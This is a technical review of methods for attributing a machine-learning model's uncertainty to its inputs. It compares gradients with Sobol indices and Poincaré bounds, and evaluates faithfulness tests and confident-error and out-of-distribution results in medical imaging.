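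The same idea extends to neural networks. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) treats each pixel of a handwritten digit as a normal variable centred on its actual value, and estimates how sensitive a network is to each pixel. The network had learned to tell 0, 6 and 8 apart. For 0 and 8, the pixels it was most sensitive to were mostly in the middle, where an 8 has a crossing and a 0 has a hole. For 6, they were in the upper right corner, where an 8 has a stroke and a 6 does not.

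### Where they part

At the point (0, 0), the gradient of Y = X₁ + 2X₁X₂ is (1, 0), so a small change to X₂ alone has no effect on Y there. But when both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the total Sobol index of X₂ is 0.8. Both results are correct because X₂ has no effect only when X₁ is exactly 0, which is rare, and its effect grows as X₁ gets further from 0.

The difference between the two methods depends on how widely the inputs vary. If both inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 around (0, 0), the total index of X₂ is only 4%, and ignoring X₂ does little harm. At 0.5 the index is 50%, and at 1 it is 80%. The gradient is the same in all three cases, and error propagation attributes none of the variance to X₂. With a standard deviation of 1, it also gives a variance of 1 for Y, when the true variance is 5.

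The opposite mistake occurs at (2, −0.5), where the gradient is (0, 4), so X₁ seems irrelevant although its total index is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an important feature can seem irrelevant wherever a function is locally flat, as entropy is at its maximum.

Variance shares can also miss a source of uncertainty, which matters more when the uncertainty is epistemic. For example, an ensemble of two models might value houses using training data that stop at 5,000 square feet. Both models value a house of that size at $1.7 million, but for each additional square foot, one adds $200 and the other adds $300. A surveyor measures a house at 6,500 square feet, with a standard error of 10 square feet.

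The members output $2.0 million and $2.15 million, so their disagreement has a standard deviation of $75,000. The measurement error contributes about $250 × 10 = $2,500, or 0.1% of the combined variance, so a variance decomposition over the measurement errors would attribute almost none of the uncertainty to floor area. The gradient of the disagreement would show that floor area matters, because the standard deviation grows by $50 with every extra square foot. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 5,000 square feet would assign floor area the whole $75,000, even though measuring the house again would barely reduce the uncertainty.

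Gradients and variance decomposition differ most when an input never varies. In the turbine data that Depeweg and colleagues analysed, air temperature and pressure were constant, so their Sobol indices would be zero, although the epistemic uncertainty was very sensitive to both.

Floor area would probably have a large index if the analysis covered all the houses in a county instead of one house with a measurement error. But that index would reflect why prices differ between houses, and would do little to explain why the models disagree on this one.

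Gradients and variance decomposition can also disagree when inputs are dependent. Suppose columns A and B are always equal and a model outputs B + 5(A − B). On real data the second term is always zero, so the output is B. But the gradient is (5, −4), which makes A look most important. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests gradient methods on a similar construction, in which two models agree on all the data that can occur but have different slopes. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a time-series version of integrated gradients all assigned importance to a variable that should have had none. In the example of A and B, though, the large gradient is a useful warning if the sensor that measures A might fail.

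### Averaging the gradient over many cases

A gradient describes a model's behavior only near the point where it is computed, so one solution is to compute it at many points. The derivative-based global sensitivity measure of an input is the average of the squared partial derivative of the output with respect to that input, taken over the distribution of all the inputs, E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²]. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

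The Poincaré inequality connects this measure to the total Sobol index. It limits the variance of a smooth function of one random variable to at most C times the function's average squared slope, where C is a constant that depends only on the variable's distribution. A function's values can therefore vary widely only if the function is steep somewhere. C is 1/π² for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and it equals the variable's variance for a normal distribution.

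To reach the Sobol index, hold every input except Xᵢ fixed. The output is then a function of Xᵢ alone, so the inequality limits its variance. Averaging both sides over the other inputs turns the left side into E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)], the numerator of the total index. Dividing by Var(Y) gives

Tᵢ ≤ Cᵢ × E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(Y).

For a normal input, the right side has the same form as a share from error propagation, except that it averages the squared gradient over the whole distribution instead of evaluating it at one point.

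In the running example, the squared derivative with respect to X₁ is (1 + 2X₂)², which averages 5. The squared derivative with respect to X₂ is 4X₁², which averages 4. The variance of Y is 5 and both constants are 1, so the bounds are 1 for X₁ and 0.8 for X₂. These equal the total indices, even though the derivative with respect to X₂ is zero at (0, 0).

*On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) shows when the bound is exact. For a normally distributed input, it is exact if the output is linear in that input whenever the others are held fixed. The slope may depend on the other inputs, as it does here, so the bound can be exact even when inputs interact, but not when the output is curved in that input.

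The bound is mainly useful for screening. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss suggest in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2018) that an engineer can treat an input as unimportant if its bound is below about 5%, without computing its Sobol index. The index can't exceed the bound but can be far below it, so a high bound doesn't show that an input is important.

The bound also works for outputs other than predictions. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2023) applies it to information gain, which measures how much one can learn about an unknown quantity from a set of observations, because estimating the Sobol indices directly could take too many evaluations. One could also apply it to a classifier's entropy, to get an upper limit on each feature's share of the variation in entropy from case to case.

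### How loose the bound can be

Let Y = sin(5X), where X is standard normal. X is the only input, so its total index is 1. The derivative is 5 cos(5X), and its square averages about 25 × 0.5 = 12.5. The variance of Y is about 0.5. Dividing 12.5 by 0.5 gives a bound of about 25, but the index cannot exceed 1.

The sine wave stays between −1 and 1, but it rises and falls so often that its slope is steep almost everywhere. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows how this inflates the derivative measure. The formula splits the output into uncorrelated components that oscillate more and more. The Sobol index adds up the components' variances, while the derivative measure multiplies each variance by a number that grows with the oscillation before adding them. For a standard normal input, the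 components are polynomials and the multiplier is the degree. The output Y = X² has all its variance at degree 2, so the derivative-based bound on its Sobol index is 2. The variance of sin(5X) is spread over many degrees that average 25, so its bound is 25.

The bounds can also be looser for some inputs than for others, which can change the ranking. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) examines an example from Sobol and Kucherenko with four uniform inputs between 0 and 1. The output is the sum of the inputs' deviations from ½, plus 50(X₁ − ½)(X₂ − ½)⁵. X₁ and X₂ have the same total index, 0.289, and the other two have 0.237. The bounds are 0.35 for X₁, 0.94 for X₂ and 0.29 for the others. X₂ looks far more important than X₁ only because the fifth power makes the output very steep near the ends of X₂'s range.

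Yue and Ökten also studied a model of a 14-node electricity grid, where the inputs were the power at each node and the output was the voltage at one of them. Node 4 had the second-highest total index, 0.22, but its derivative score was at most 0.003% of the sum of all the scores. This is consistent with the inequality, which uses an input's own score rather than its share of the total. But someone who ranked the nodes by those shares would have discarded one of the most important.

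Noise can also distort derivatives estimated by comparing outputs at neighbouring points. In another of Yue and Ökten's tests, the points were 0.001 apart and the output had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two noisy outputs typically differ by about 0.014 by chance, and dividing by 0.001 turns this into a slope error of about 14. Squaring that error adds about 200 to every input's score, when the true scores run from 9 to 108. The ranking mostly survived, but the differences between inputs shrank. With ten times as much noise, the scores no longer identified the important inputs. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it computes derivatives without subtracting outputs.

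To fix this, they replace each derivative with the slope between two points drawn at random from the input's whole range. For Y = X² with a standard normal input, this gives the correct index of 1, where the derivative bound gives 2. For sin(5X), it gives about 7.9, which is better than the derivative bound of 25 but still useless as a share of variance. On the grid, the method and the Sobol indices ranked the same six nodes highest, in a slightly different order. The method needs about ten times as many model runs per random starting point as the derivative method, and its scores still got worse when the noise was high.

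Transforming the inputs can make the derivative-based upper bound on the Sobol indices useless, even when the indices themselves stay the same. For Y = X₁ + X₂ with standard normal inputs, the bound equals the Sobol index of each input, 0.5. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss show that if each input is first converted to its percentile, so that it is uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared derivative becomes infinite, because near 0 and 1 a tiny change in percentile means a very large change in the original value.

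### Tighter bounds

In recent work, Heredia, Joulin and Roustant improve the bound by multiplying the squared derivative by a weight that depends on the input's value before averaging. For a uniform input between 0 and 1, one standard weight is x(1 − x)/2, which reduces the influence of steep slopes near the ends and makes the bound exact for straight lines.

One of their test functions is X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + X₄⁴ + X₅⁵. The last term is nearly flat over most of its range and steep near 1. The total index of X₅ is 0.16. The ordinary bound is 0.73, and the bound with the standard weight is 0.29. They also build a weight from the data, using 150 runs to estimate how the average output changes with the input. If this estimate is accurate, the bound falls to the true value of 0.16.

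The weight from the data requires a curve that only rises or only falls. In a model of river flooding, the new bounds were close to the true indices for the most influential inputs, except for levee height when the output was annual cost. A higher levee reduces flood damage but costs more to maintain, so the annual cost first falls and then rises as levee height increases.

Gradients can also help estimate the Sobol indices themselves. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues fit their wiggling components to the model's outputs and gradients together, then get the indices from the coefficients, as Du does. On the flood model, this was more accurate than fitting the outputs alone at the same points. The method is worthwhile if computing a gradient takes as much computation as a single model run. If the engineer has to estimate the gradient by changing each of the eight inputs in turn, it takes eight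 extra runs, and using those runs to evaluate more points works about as well. Neural networks are a favourable case because one backward pass computes the whole gradient.

*Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) presents another way to reduce the computation, by training a Gaussian process to learn the derivative-based sensitivity measures and choosing simulation runs for that purpose.

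All these bounds assume independent inputs. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) relaxes this by grouping the inputs into blocks. Inputs in the same block may depend on each other, but the blocks must be independent. In the flood model, one block contains river flow and riverbed roughness, and another contains the river's length and width. With only 80 sampled points and one common model of dependence, the weighted bounds were better than the ordinary ones for every block, and nearly all were accurate. The exception was again the bound for levee height when the output was cost. Under a second model of dependence, the bound for flow and roughness was also poor. Each bound covers a whole block, so it cannot separate the influence of flow from that of roughness.

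### Choosing between them

Gradients take less computation than variance decomposition. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a gradient takes one or a few passes through the network, whereas methods that alter features one at a time need at least one run per feature. Sobol indices need at least one run per feature for every sampled case.

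In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) recommend that engineers start with a global analysis to find the dominant inputs and check that the model respects the physics, then use local explanations to examine individual failures and anomalies. An overseer deciding a single case usually needs the local explanation. Global indices are better suited to decisions about the model or the data. Schuler, for example, used them to drop the fare and the number of parents or children aboard from the *Titanic* model before retraining it.

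| | Gradient at one case | Averaged squared derivatives | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How would the score move if this input changed slightly? | How steep is the output in this input, on average? | How much variance would go if this input were known, or remain if only it were unknown? |
| Scope | One case | A chosen population | A chosen population |
| Model access | Gradients | Gradients, or many closely spaced runs | Outputs only |
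| Cost | One or a few passes | One gradient per sampled case | N(d + 2) runs for d inputs and N samples |
| Interactions | Reflected only at the current values | Included but not separated | Separated by comparing first-order and total indices |
| Dependent inputs | Can react to combinations that never occur | Bound needs independent inputs or blocks | Indices no longer add up as shares |
| Overseer's question | Would a small correction to this value make the model surer? | Which inputs are safe to ignore? | Which input is most worth measuring in cases like these? |

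## Do these explanations show what the uncertainty estimate depends on?

Researchers can't tell whether an uncertainty map faithfully shows why a network is unsure just by looking at it. A map that highlights a dog's blurred face looks convincing even if the network is unsure because of the background or a texture that no person would notice. To test the map, researchers have to change something, such as the input, the training data or the random seed, and check whether the uncertainty or the explanation responds as it should.

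*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test is whether the scores add up to the quantity explained, and complete methods pass it automatically. The other tests are more demanding, but each can give the wrong result.

### Replacing the highest-scored features

The most common test replaces the features one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the uncertainty after each replacement. If the explanation is faithful, the uncertainty should drop early. Suppose an input has an uncertainty of 1 and three features, and feature A causes most of it. If the explanation ranks A first, the uncertainty might fall to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as the replacements accumulate, an average of 0.2. If it ranks A last, the values might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, an average of 0.6. Researchers call this average the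 area under the curve, and lower is better.

Bley and colleagues ran this test, known as feature flipping, on seven datasets, using ensembles of ten networks and the 100 most uncertain test cases from each dataset. Their covariance method, with LRP as the explainer and only the diagonal of the table, averaged 0.269 (lower is better). Shapley values estimated by sampling and applied directly to the ensemble's variance averaged 0.303, integrated gradients 0.333 and the plain gradient 0.482. The covariance method was best or tied for best on six datasets, and Shapley sampling was best on the seventh. With dropout instead of ensembles, the covariance method still scored best at 0.354, but integrated gradients (0.422) did better than Shapley sampling (0.438).

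The test result depends on what replaces the removed feature. Suppose a model's prediction for a 6,500-square-foot house with nine bathrooms is uncertain because the training data contains few houses that large. Replacing the floor area with the average, 2,000 square feet, produces a small house with nine bathrooms, which is even more unusual. The uncertainty may rise, and the test would then penalise an explanation that correctly attributed the uncertainty to floor area.

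Bley and colleagues avoid such combinations by drawing the replacement from values that fit the remaining features, but the replacement can then be too close to the original value. A house with nine bathrooms is probably large, so the replacement for 6,500 square feet might be 6,000, and the uncertainty would hardly change. The test would again give the correct explanation little credit, at least until it had also replaced the number of bathrooms.

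### The blurring test

With images, researchers usually blur the pixels an explanation scores highest. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used this test to compare UA-Backprop with seven other methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They chose the 500 images with the highest epistemic uncertainty from each dataset (100 from MNIST), blurred up to 2% or 5% of the pixels, and recorded the largest fraction by which the uncertainty fell.

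UA-Backprop had the best average reduction, 0.607. Blur IG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred copy of the picture, came second with 0.581, and counterfactual CLUE came last with 0.394. But Blur IG was clearly ahead of UA-Backprop on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and about level with it on CIFAR-100. UA-Backprop led overall only because of the fourth dataset, the digits. Without the digits, Blur IG averages 0.64 and UA-Backprop 0.56.

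Blur IG may have an advantage here, since both the explanation and the test work by blurring. If one scores the same experiment by how early the uncertainty falls instead of how far, UA-Backprop still comes first, but Blur IG drops from second place to a tie for fifth.

Blurring can also make a picture unfamiliar to the network, which raises epistemic uncertainty. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues searched for the blur strength that minimised each picture's uncertainty, counted the lowest uncertainty reached at any point, and reported medians so that a few outliers would not distort the result. They left out aleatoric uncertainty because blurring removes detail, which would probably increase it.

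These precautions are reasonable, but they make the test lenient. The search includes a blur of zero, so a picture whose uncertainty rises under every nonzero blur should count as unchanged. The published comparison also has no row for randomly chosen pixels. If searching over a hundred blur strengths would lower the uncertainty somewhat for almost any set of pixels, part of each method's score does not depend on its explanation. The ranking may still hold, but a score of 0.607 does not mean that UA-Backprop found the source of 61% of the uncertainty.

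Fel and colleagues tested explanations of predictions by replacing pixels with grey, with random removal as a baseline. One simple and popular method, which finds important regions by hiding one region of the picture at a time, did worse than random removal on all four of their image models.

### Retraining without a feature

Retraining avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers delete the highest-scored features from both the training and test data, then train a new model.

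But this tests a new model, which may rely on different features from the model being explained. If the table contains a copy of the deleted column, the new model can use the copy, and a correct explanation of the old model will look wrong.

A further difficulty with uncertainty is that deleting a feature also deletes information. Take the earlier example of an outcome with mean X and standard deviation Z, where both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model's variance is Z², which averages 0.333. A model retrained without Z cannot separate cases with more noise from cases with less, so it gives every case a variance of 0.333, and the average is unchanged. A model retrained without X can no longer predict the mean accurately, so its average variance rises to 0.417. The average therefore changes only when X is deleted, even though Z is the only source of the original model's uncertainty.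 The test would have to compare variances case by case. When Z is 0.9, for example, deleting it lowers the variance from 0.81 to 0.333, as it should.

Schiller and colleagues list the tests that earlier papers used for uncertainty attributions, and retraining without the top features is not among them.

### Planting a known source

Another approach is to create the uncertainty deliberately, so that its source is known in advance. Wang and colleagues replaced a 10 × 10 patch of each test picture with the same patch from a training picture, and kept the 200 pictures whose uncertainty rose most. In each one, they then found the 10 × 10 box with the highest average score, and counted a success if the overlap between the box and the patch was more than half the total area they covered.

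UA-Backprop did best, succeeding on 26% of the pictures. FullGrad succeeded on 23%, Blur IG on 16% and integrated gradients on 8%. A box placed at random on these 32 × 32 pictures would succeed about 4% of the time, so integrated gradients did little better than chance. It had come second to UA-Backprop on the measure of how early blurring lowers uncertainty.

The reason may be that integrated gradients tends to produce scattered dots, while a search for one solid box favours smooth maps. It is also uncertain whether a correct map should highlight the patch. If a patch of sky covers a dog's ear, the network may be unsure because the ear is missing, and a faithful map could then highlight the parts of the dog that still look like a cat.

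Iversen and colleagues added five new columns to real tables and made the outcome noisier when those columns had extreme values. An explanation of the model's variance output should therefore rank those five columns highest. On a dataset of red wines, SHAP placed an average of 85% of them in its top five, integrated gradients 61% and counterfactual CLUE 38%. Picking five of the 16 columns at random would find 31% of them on average.

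The methods ranked in a different order on images. Each picture contained two handwritten digits, a white one that set the average of the outcome and a grey one that set its standard deviation. LRP assigned 94% of its total score to the grey digit, SHAP 54% and integrated gradients 38%.

Iversen and colleagues also ran a test that needs no planted columns. They added random noise to the three features with the highest average scores and checked whether the model's variance became a worse guide to the size of its errors. Integrated gradients did slightly better than SHAP on artificial data, and SHAP did better on a dataset about aircraft control. On the red wine data, the noise had no measurable effect for any explainer, so this test could not distinguish between them, though another test clearly did.

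All these tests assume that the model learned what the researchers planted. If a network did not learn that a column affects the noise, a faithful explanation should give that column a score of zero, and will therefore fail the test. Iversen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that their models' variances predicted the real errors.

Bley and colleagues removed every photograph with eyeglasses from the training data, trained five networks to classify faces as male or female, and then continued training a copy of the ensemble on the removed photographs. In the 100 test pictures whose uncertainty fell most, the covariance method had attributed much of the original uncertainty to the eyeglasses, and this share shrank after the extra training. The same happened with hats. This is good evidence that the method can find an unfamiliar object, but the researchers chose the pictures where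 the extra training helped most, and they did not compare the method with any others.

### Eight metrics on the same explanations

The most systematic comparison so far is the one by Schiller and colleagues, from March 2026. They used Wine Quality, a table with 11 columns of chemical measurements, and MNIST. They estimated uncertainty with ordinary dropout and with dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units. On the wine data they ran five explainers:

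- LRP
- integrated gradients
- input × gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by its gradient
- SHAP with random sampling
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input

Sampling took too much computation for the images, so on MNIST they used the first three plus GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP. In each case they used the diagonal of Bley and colleagues' covariance table, with the dropout passes as the ensemble members. They trained on five splits of the data and tested 100 cases from each.

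These are the results for the wine data with ordinary dropout:

| Metric | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Lower | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability (rank) | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Feature flipping | Lower | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
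| Input stability | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rank improvement | Higher | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Agreement with formula (cosine) | Higher | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with formula (rank) | Higher | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The **repeatability** test reruns the explanation of the same case with new random seeds and compares the two sets of scores. The rank correlation is 1 if the features come out in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. It was about 0.96 for LRP and the gradient methods. SHAP's order was close to random, so an overseer who ran it twice on the same case would get two nearly unrelated rankings of which measurements made the model unsure.

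The cosine version, which compares the directions of the two lists of scores, is hardly affected by this. Scores of (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although the order is reversed. This matters here because SHAP gave all 11 columns nearly the same score. Its complexity, which is the entropy of the scores, was 2.38, and the maximum for 11 features is 2.40.

An explanation must be repeatable to be useful, but repeatability is weak evidence that it is faithful. A method that ranked the columns alphabetically would get the maximum repeatability score of 1, even though it ignored the model.

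**Input stability** is measured as the largest relative change in the scores across 50 slight changes to the input. SHAP did best and LIME did by far the worst. The averages depend on a few extreme cases. The metric also divides by the original score, so a feature that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a ninefold change. SHAP's nearly equal scores include few such tiny values, which may be why it did so well.

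To measure **rank improvement**, the researchers changed one feature to an extreme value, four standard deviations above its mean, and checked whether it moved up the ranking. The metric is the old rank minus the new rank, divided by the old rank. On MNIST, they inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each picture. The average was negative for every explainer, between −0.14 and −0.44, which means that patches that should have become more important fell in rank on average.

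The formula makes this look somewhat worse than it is. A feature that moves from fourth to second scores 0.5, but one that moves from second to fourth scores −1. If the explainer shuffled the 11 wine columns at random each time, the average would be about −0.65 rather than zero. SHAP's −0.50 is roughly what chance would produce, and the scores on MNIST could be negative even if half of the patches rose in rank. Schiller and colleagues suspect that the way they altered the pictures may also have lowered the scores.

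**Agreement with a formula.** The last two metrics compare the attribution with a calculation of how dropout's randomness should affect the explanation. If a hidden unit has an activation of 2 and dropout switches it off with probability 0.1, its activation has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36. If a feature's score changes by 0.5 when that activation changes by 1, the hidden unit contributes 0.5² × 0.36 = 0.09 to the variance of the score. The feature's expected attribution is the sum of the contributions from all the hidden units.

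Rank improvement and agreement with the formula are both supposed to measure whether added uncertainty reaches the attributions, which Schiller and colleagues call conveyance. On the wine data, both metrics rank the gradient methods and LRP above SHAP and LIME. But their scores for individual cases are almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between about −0.11 and 0.09. The researchers conclude that the two metrics capture different aspects of conveyance, though it is also possible that one of them does not measure it. Either way, an overseer judging an individual case can't assume that a good result on one metric means a good result on the other.

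The explainers barely differed on feature flipping, the metric closest to faithfulness. On MNIST with ordinary dropout, all four scored between 0.745 and 0.749. Changing the uncertainty estimate had a much larger effect. Switching to dropconnect lowered the scores to about 0.5, although the researchers applied it only to the last layer. Scores above 1 on the wine data suggest that replacing features often increased the uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues regard this as a basic limitation of the test, because an input with replaced features may be unlike anything in the training data.

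They also checked whether the ranking of the explainers stays the same from one case to another. For feature flipping, this consistency was 0.85 on the wine data but only 0.26 on MNIST. The ranking on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to the ranking on another.

### Do gradient methods win?

Schiller and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods consistently outperform SHAP and LIME on repeatability and conveyance. Their results support this for the combination they tested, but not for the two kinds of explainer in general.

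The covariance method counts the sampling noise in SHAP and LIME scores as disagreement between ensemble members. Suppose the true variance of the members' attributions is 0.04 for one column and 0.01 for another, and sampling adds 1 to both. The scores become 1.04 and 1.01, so the fourfold difference almost disappears, and the order could easily change in the next run. This would produce the nearly equal, randomly ordered scores in the table. Schiller and colleagues expected this problem and included SHAP and LIME to test whether their metrics would detect it.

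Shapley values don't require sampling either. With 11 columns there are only 2,048 subsets, so one could compute the values exactly for every dropout pass and eliminate the sampling noise.

The formula in the last two metrics is a linear approximation, so an explainer whose scores respond smoothly to small changes inside the network will match it better than one that samples at random. The formula is therefore a reasonable check on the arithmetic of the covariance method, but not a fair way to compare explainers.

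SHAP does much better when researchers apply it directly to an uncertainty score. It beat integrated gradients at finding planted noise in every table that Iversen and colleagues tried, and Shapley sampling beat integrated gradients on average in Bley and colleagues' ensembles. LRP, which Schiller and colleagues group with the gradient methods, performed most consistently across the three studies, but it did much worse than SHAP in the tests with planted columns.

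None of these studies included Sobol indices, and no published test appears to compare gradient methods with Sobol indices or Shapley effects as explanations of uncertainty. The nearest is a 2021 comparison by Fel and colleagues, which tested explanations of predictions. For 2,000 photographs, they removed the pixels each method scored highest and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. Integrated gradients did better than total Sobol indices on three of four networks, by about 0.014 each time, and worse on the fourth, by 0.002. On film reviews, the Sobol method beat every gradient method on both language models tested.

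These results cannot safely be applied to uncertainty. Removing pixels that support a label nearly always lowers that label's score, but it can either raise or lower an entropy, and an unsigned Sobol index does not show which.

### Why the ranking changes with the test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the tests disagree because the explanations are ambiguous, so better experiments may not show which test is right. An explanation is faithful if it makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of scores does not specify what the claim is. "Floor area: 0.6" could mean that the output will change by 0.6 if floor area changes, that the output depends on floor area more than on anything else, or that floor area alone is enough to produce the output.

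Eight published criteria for judging explanations can be sorted into three groups. The first group tests whether the scores predict how much the output changes. The second, which includes feature flipping and the blurring test, tests whether disturbing the highest-scoring features changes the output. The third tests whether those features alone are enough to preserve the output.

A small example shows how far the groups can diverge. A model has four features and a score of 20, and removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The features interact, so removing two at once can have a much larger effect than the separate drops suggest. Three explanations compete:

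| Scores for the four features | Top two features | Error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row does better in one test because it is right about what happens if one feature changes, and the one in the bottom row does better in the other because it is right about which pair's removal would harm the model most. More data would not resolve this disagreement, since there is no measurement error here and the model is fully known.

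Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss uncertainty, but their analysis also applies to it, with one complication. Testing whether the top features alone can keep the uncertainty high means removing all the others, and almost any input with most of its features missing will be unlike the data an ensemble was trained on. The uncertainty would probably stay high whichever features remained, so this kind of test would be nearly useless for epistemic uncertainty.

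They advise choosing the test according to what people will use the explanation for. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the main reasons for the refusal. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. If the record of credit use contained an error, correcting it would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed items would, but the applicant would have no reason to check it.

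The same could happen when a model is unsure because two measurements contradict each other. Shapley values would divide the resulting uncertainty between the two, and both could rank below a third measurement, even if correcting either of them would reduce the uncertainty more than correcting the third. Someone who can repeat only one measurement needs to know how much correcting each one would reduce the uncertainty, so the test should correct one value at a time.

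Bley and colleagues' experiment with eyeglasses and hats comes closest to this ideal, though for developers rather than overseers. A developer who learned that eyeglasses were causing the uncertainty would add photographs of people wearing them and train the model again, as the experiment did. An overseer would instead repeat the measurement or retake the photograph that the explanation points to, and see whether the model becomes more certain. None of these studies did that; they used blurred pixels, simulated values and artificial noise in place of a better reading.

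## What if the uncertainty estimate itself is wrong?

An uncertainty attribution divides up whatever uncertainty score the model outputs. If the score is wrong, the attribution can be perfectly faithful to it and still mislead the overseer about the risk of error. Tests of attributions don't catch this because they don't check the score itself. Schiller and colleagues, for example, count an attribution as correct if it reflects how the model estimates uncertainty.

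Suppose a model gives a retinal scan a 0.99 probability of being healthy, but the patient has a disease that was missing from the training data. The entropy is only 0.056 nats. A complete attribution has to divide that entropy among the pixels, and it might assign most of it to a slightly blurred edge. That could accurately explain why the probability is 0.99 and not 1, but it would not explain why the answer is wrong.

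### Confident errors

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang and colleagues showed confident errors to medical experts and measured how common such errors were with a score called σ-risk. They normalised the uncertainty scores, kept the cases that scored below 0.1 and calculated the fraction that the model got wrong. On a lung cancer dataset, σ-risk was 2.6% with entropy as the uncertainty score and 0.8% with their own method. On a colorectal cancer dataset, entropy did better, with 0% against 1.6%.

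An error rate of 0.8% among confident predictions can be worse than it sounds when a disease is rare. About 19 in every 1,000 people in the lung cancer data had the disease. If a model were confident about 900 of those 1,000 people and wrong about 0.8% of the 900, it would make about seven confident errors. If all seven were missed cancers, the model would have confidently missed more than a third of the people with the disease. The measure also doesn't account for how many predictions are confident, so a method that made only one confident prediction, and got it right, would get a perfect score of zero.

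An ensemble does not always help. If annotators consistently mislabelled one kind of scan, every member would learn the same mistake and give the wrong answer a high probability. The estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would both be close to zero, so there would be almost no uncertainty to attribute to any source.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A model's uncertainty should rise when an input is unlike the training data. Researchers test this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two familiar scans score 0.1 and 0.3 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.2 and 0.4, the unfamiliar scan scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means familiar inputs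 tend to score higher.

Wang and colleagues trained networks on retinal scans that were either normal or showed one of three conditions. They tested the uncertainty scores on chest X-rays and on retinal scans from another collection, which included known and unseen conditions. They also trained networks on blood cells and tested them on unseen types of bone marrow cell.

| Uncertainty score | Retina, known conditions, new collection | Retina, unseen conditions | Chest X-rays (retinal networks) | Unseen bone marrow cells |
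|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.674 | 0.386 | 0.826 | 0.884 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.661 | 0.392 | 0.844 | 0.880 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.739 | 0.497 | 0.900 | 0.943 |
| egRUE (the researchers' own) | 0.961 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

On the unseen retinal conditions, the deep ensemble did no better than chance, and entropy and dropout did worse. When a scan of a familiar condition was paired with a scan of an unseen one, the familiar scan had the higher entropy in about 61% of pairs, so an overseer who checked the scans with the highest entropy would tend to pick familiar scans over unseen ones. This may be because the unseen conditions include age-related macular degeneration. Drusen and choroidal neovascularization, two of the conditions the networks were trained on, are typical signs of that disease, so the networks may have detected those signs and made confident predictions. The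 same scores did well on the bone marrow cells.

egRUE, the researchers' own score based on reconstruction errors, looks best here, with an AUROC of 0.977. But it scored almost as high, 0.961, on known conditions from the new collection, so it may mostly be detecting a different scanner or way of preparing the images. The 0.977 therefore does not show that egRUE can recognise an unfamiliar disease.

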